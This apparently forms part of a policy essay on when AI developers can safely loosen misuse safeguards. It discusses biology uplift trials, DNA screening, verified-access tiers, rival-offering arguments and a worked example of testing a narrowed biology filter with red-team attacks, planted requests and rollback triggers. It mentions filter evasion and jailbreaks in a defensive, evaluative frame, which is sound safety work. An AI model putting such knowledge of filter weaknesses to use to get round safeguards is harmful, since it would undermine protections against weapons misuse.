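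If 6.6 per cent of people succeed at a task both with and without the model, researchers need about 660 people in each group to bring the expected upper bound on the ratio of the two success rates down to 1.5. For an easier task that 55 per cent complete, about 40 in each group are enough. Trials of single steps are therefore far more practical, but they are weaker evidence about whether someone could complete the whole sequence.

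The trial is even weaker evidence for loosening safeguards on the models of late 2026. Most of the work involved models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. On the cloning task, the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, which newer models may well get right. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those given access to models never uploaded a picture to one. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do, or of what they could do with better tools.

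Newer models score very well on written tests. GPT-6.2 answered about 61 per cent of the questions in SecureBio's virology test, while the expert baseline was 21.6 per cent. But the trial suggests that such scores overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the lab, and neither number measures the uplift that today's models provide.

The trial also covered only novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may gain more, since they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. A trial with undergraduates provides almost no evidence about state weapons programmes, which also worry Anthropic.

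Still, the trial was decent evidence that the mid-2025 models did not dramatically help novices, and much better evidence than a year without an attack. Its main weakness as a basis for policy is that the results came out six months after the last session, and developers replace their models about that often. A developer that wants to rely on such trials should start them before release and repeat at least the most informative steps for each major model.

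### Another barrier

A developer could drop a safeguard on a capable model if something else reliably stopped the harm. This happens fairly often in cybersecurity, where a filter that blocks instructions for exploiting a software flaw protects few people once nearly everyone has installed the patch.

In biology, screening DNA orders is an obvious candidate. An attacker who can't obtain the DNA may get no further, however good the model's advice. But the screening would have to cover every supplier, since the attacker needs only one that doesn't check. It would also have to stop people who have the model's help. In SecureBio's tests, a version of GPT-6.2 without safeguards scored 69.8 per cent on a benchmark for evading screening software. The score doesn't measure the share of real orders that would get through, but it means OpenAI could hardly cite DNA screening as a reason to drop the safeguards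 that stop its model from helping people evade it.

The difficulty of laboratory work is also a barrier. Only 9 of the 153 people in the novice trial finished the core tasks, with or without a model. That low rate would be much less reassuring if a thousand people a year wanted to make a weapon than if two did.

Outside barriers can also disappear. A screening company may go bankrupt or stop checking small orders, and it has no duty to warn an AI developer. A developer that relies on such a barrier should test it regularly and keep its own safeguard ready to switch back on.

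### Verified access

If a developer can't show that a capability is safe for everybody, it can loosen the rules for people it has checked. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed in partnership with the US government, gives life-science professionals access to Claude models with safeguards that permit more biology work. OpenAI has a similar scheme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the company considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers.

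Cybersecurity schemes admit more people. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber lets individuals verify their identity and companies apply for a whole team. People who provide further proof that they defend computer systems can request more access. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

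Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and investigating break-ins. Security teams, maintainers of open-source software and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can qualify.
- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Individual researchers can't apply, and the filters still block actions such as deploying ransomware.
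- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 under the program's different settings by giving it ten multi-stage hacking challenges, five times each.

| Access | Attempts in which a filter intervened | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 50 of 50 | 0 |
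| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 68 per cent of the attempts. The Mythos 5.2 page gives Opus 5.5 a score of 67.6 per cent on the same benchmark without any safeguards. Red Team Access therefore seems to remove all of the filters' protection for this kind of work, leaving only the vetting and monitoring.

Verified access is a good way to learn what useful work a safeguard has been preventing. Members of Project Glasswing, an earlier Anthropic scheme that is now part of the program, used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified software flaws in their systems between April and July 2026. A developer can also see which blocks interrupted legitimate work. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends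 that developers record such lessons and work together to identify good practice.

Giving access only to verified users is a poor way to learn what would happen if everybody had access. Suppose one member of the public in 100,000 would misuse a capability, and vetting removes 99 per cent of such people. The expected number of misusers among 10,000 verified users is then 0.001, so a year without misuse would be nearly certain however dangerous the capability is. Verified users also know that the company is watching and that they could lose their access, so they may behave better than they otherwise would.

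Bad news from a verified group is much more informative than good news. If a few thousand checked users produce even one serious case of misuse, the vetting has failed, and probably not only once. Checking users' identities also doesn't establish what they intend to do. The people Anthropic banned in September 2026 over possible weapons work were real working scientists.

A developer can learn only from use that it can observe. Anthropic requires participants in its cyber program to allow data retention, but Help Net Security reports that Anthropic exempts organisations it had already approved to use its strongest models without storing data. The exemption should end when Anthropic introduces a system that monitors data stored on the customer's side. Until then, a lack of reported misuse from those organisations deserves less weight.

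### When rivals already offer the capability

A developer may argue that its safeguard has become pointless because a competitor provides the same help without one. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguard requirements on these grounds, but only if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

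A rival's model that answers dangerous questions may not offer the same help, because its answers may be wrong or less useful. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safeguard turns away 100 would-be attackers a year and 80 of them switch to a rival. The safeguard prevents the equivalent of 20 assisted attackers if the rival's model is just as useful to them, and 60 if it is half as useful. To confirm that a rival offers the same help, a developer should therefore put both models through the same capability tests, with safeguards off.

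The condition about overall risk is sensible, but a company can satisfy it too easily by looking only at its own contribution. Ten developers might each add a little risk and correctly point out that nine others exist. Together, they would also make dangerous help cheaper, more convenient and easier to find.

Requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival prevents two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other. But the clause ties the minimum level of protection to the least careful developer. If that developer has published a capable model's weights, which anyone can run without a filter, almost any safeguard is "more protective", and only the condition about overall risk still constrains OpenAI.

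The requirement to acknowledge the change is probably the most valuable part, because it lets outsiders test the claim and the rival dispute it. The argument works best as a reason to restore safeguards, though developers mention this use least. If a rival later adds safeguards or withdraws its model, the reason for the loosening is gone, and the developer should restore its own safeguards.

### How to make the decision

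Good evidence can still lead to a bad decision if the people who want to loosen a safeguard also decide how to interpret the results. The simplest protection is to write down what would count as success before collecting them. NASA's engineers went wrong partly because they redefined failure after seeing cracks.

A criterion sometimes turns out to be unreasonable, and the novice trial shows an honest way to change it. After the work had finished, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for producing the harmless virus to a fifth of the original because of limits in the materials they had supplied. They did this before learning which participants had used a model, so they couldn't choose a mark that favoured either result. An AI developer could similarly let staff adjust a test of two filters before they know which filter produced which results.

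Somebody who gains nothing from the loosening should also review it. SecureBio has published conditions for its own assessments. It discloses which versions of a model it could use, accepts no funding that depends on the results, and lets no developer control its work. These conditions are sound, but a developer can still choose a friendly reviewer or allow too little time, so the developer should name the reviewer and the amount of access before the work begins.

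Developers should loosen a safeguard in small, reversible steps. OpenAI took roughly this approach to a restriction on its own training. On 28 August 2026, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, it restarted a large training run but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. It tied the restart to specific improvements, not to the number of weeks without an incident.

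Before each step, the developer should state what would make it restore the old rule, as the FAA did with engine shutdown rates. Staff should be able to measure this trigger within days. It could be a fall in the share of planted requests they catch, for example. A single person on duty should be able to restore a safeguard, even though loosening it took several signatures. The developer can also restore a safeguard for only some users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

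The EU's AI Act already contains a test for loosening safeguards. The Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and attaches extra duties to them. Under Article 7(3), the European Commission may remove a use from the list only if the system no longer poses any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and if removing it does not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law.

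A clean record is only one of many factors in this test. The Commission must also consider how severe the harm could be, how easily people could correct or reverse it, and how much good the system does. The test for adding a use is different. The Commission must show that the use is at least as risky as those already on the list, but it doesn't have to show that existing law fails to protect people.

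The second condition for removal would be a useful addition to a developer's own policy because it concerns the protection that remains after the change, which a good record under the old rule doesn't measure. Taken literally, though, it is too strict for most filters, because narrowing a filter nearly always reduces protection slightly. A developer could instead set the largest loss of protection it would accept and prove that the new filter stays within that limit.

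### An example: narrowing a biology filter

Suppose a developer's filter sends every question about viruses to a weaker model. The developer wants its strongest model to answer textbook questions, such as how vaccines work or why a test can miss an infection. Laboratory methods and anything about altering a virus would stay blocked. (All the figures below are invented.)

The developer first rewrites the filter's rules and retrains it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The developer then runs the new filter for two weeks alongside the old one, which still decides what to block. The old filter blocks 200,000 requests in that time, and the new one would have allowed 150,000 of them.

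Experts read a random 3,000 of those 150,000 and find nothing dangerous. By the rule of three, up to 0.1 per cent could still be dangerous, or 150 requests in two weeks. The random sample shows that the change would help many harmless users, but not that it is safe. The experts therefore also read the released requests closest to the boundary and those from accounts with other suspicious activity. If they find a dangerous one, the developer has to revise the rules and repeat the exercise.

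Next, other experts write 1,000 dangerous requests disguised as textbook questions, and the developer puts all of them through both filters. It has decided beforehand that the new filter's miss rate may exceed the old one's by at most 1 percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. The old filter misses 20 and the new one 25, which looks like a pass. But the upper bound on the difference is approximately

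(b − c) ÷ n + 1.645 × √(b + c) ÷ n

where n is the number of requests, b is the number that only the new filter missed, and c is the number that only the old one missed. If b is 15 and c is 10, the bound is 1.3 percentage points, and the new filter fails. Had the test used 4,000 requests with the same proportions, the bound would have been 0.9 and the filter would have passed. The developer may run a larger test, provided that it starts afresh and doesn't simply keep adding requests until it likes the answer.

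A filter's miss rate doesn't measure how well it withstands a patient attacker, who needs only one trick that works repeatedly. So the developer also pays several teams to attack each filter for the same number of hours, and compares how long they take to find a reliable way through each one. It repeats some of the attacks with the filter switched off to check whether the model itself still refuses the dangerous requests.

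Finally, experts compare how the strong and weaker models answer the newly allowed questions. If the strong model's answers would help more with the blocked work, the developer puts those questions back behind the filter. The developer would need a trial like the one with 153 novices to remove the filter altogether, but not to allow these questions, because it isn't claiming that the model is harmless.

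If the new filter passes, the developer turns it on for a random 1 per cent of users, then 10 per cent, then everyone. It continues to plant test requests, and it keeps the old filter running without blocking anything, to count what it would have stopped. The developer should watch most closely in the months after the change becomes public, when attackers the old filter discouraged may hear about it.

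Any of the following should stop the expansion or bring the old filter back:

- reviewers confirm a dangerous answer that the old filter would have blocked
- monitoring catches a smaller share of the planted requests than the developer had promised
- somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on the new filter and not on the old one
- the developer replaces the model with one that is better at biology and hasn't repeated the tests

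User complaints are a good reason to begin this process, but they can't make up for a failed test. If the filter fails and the developer can't improve it, virologists would still have a reasonable claim to the stronger model. The developer could then offer the model to laboratories it has checked and leave the public filter unchanged.
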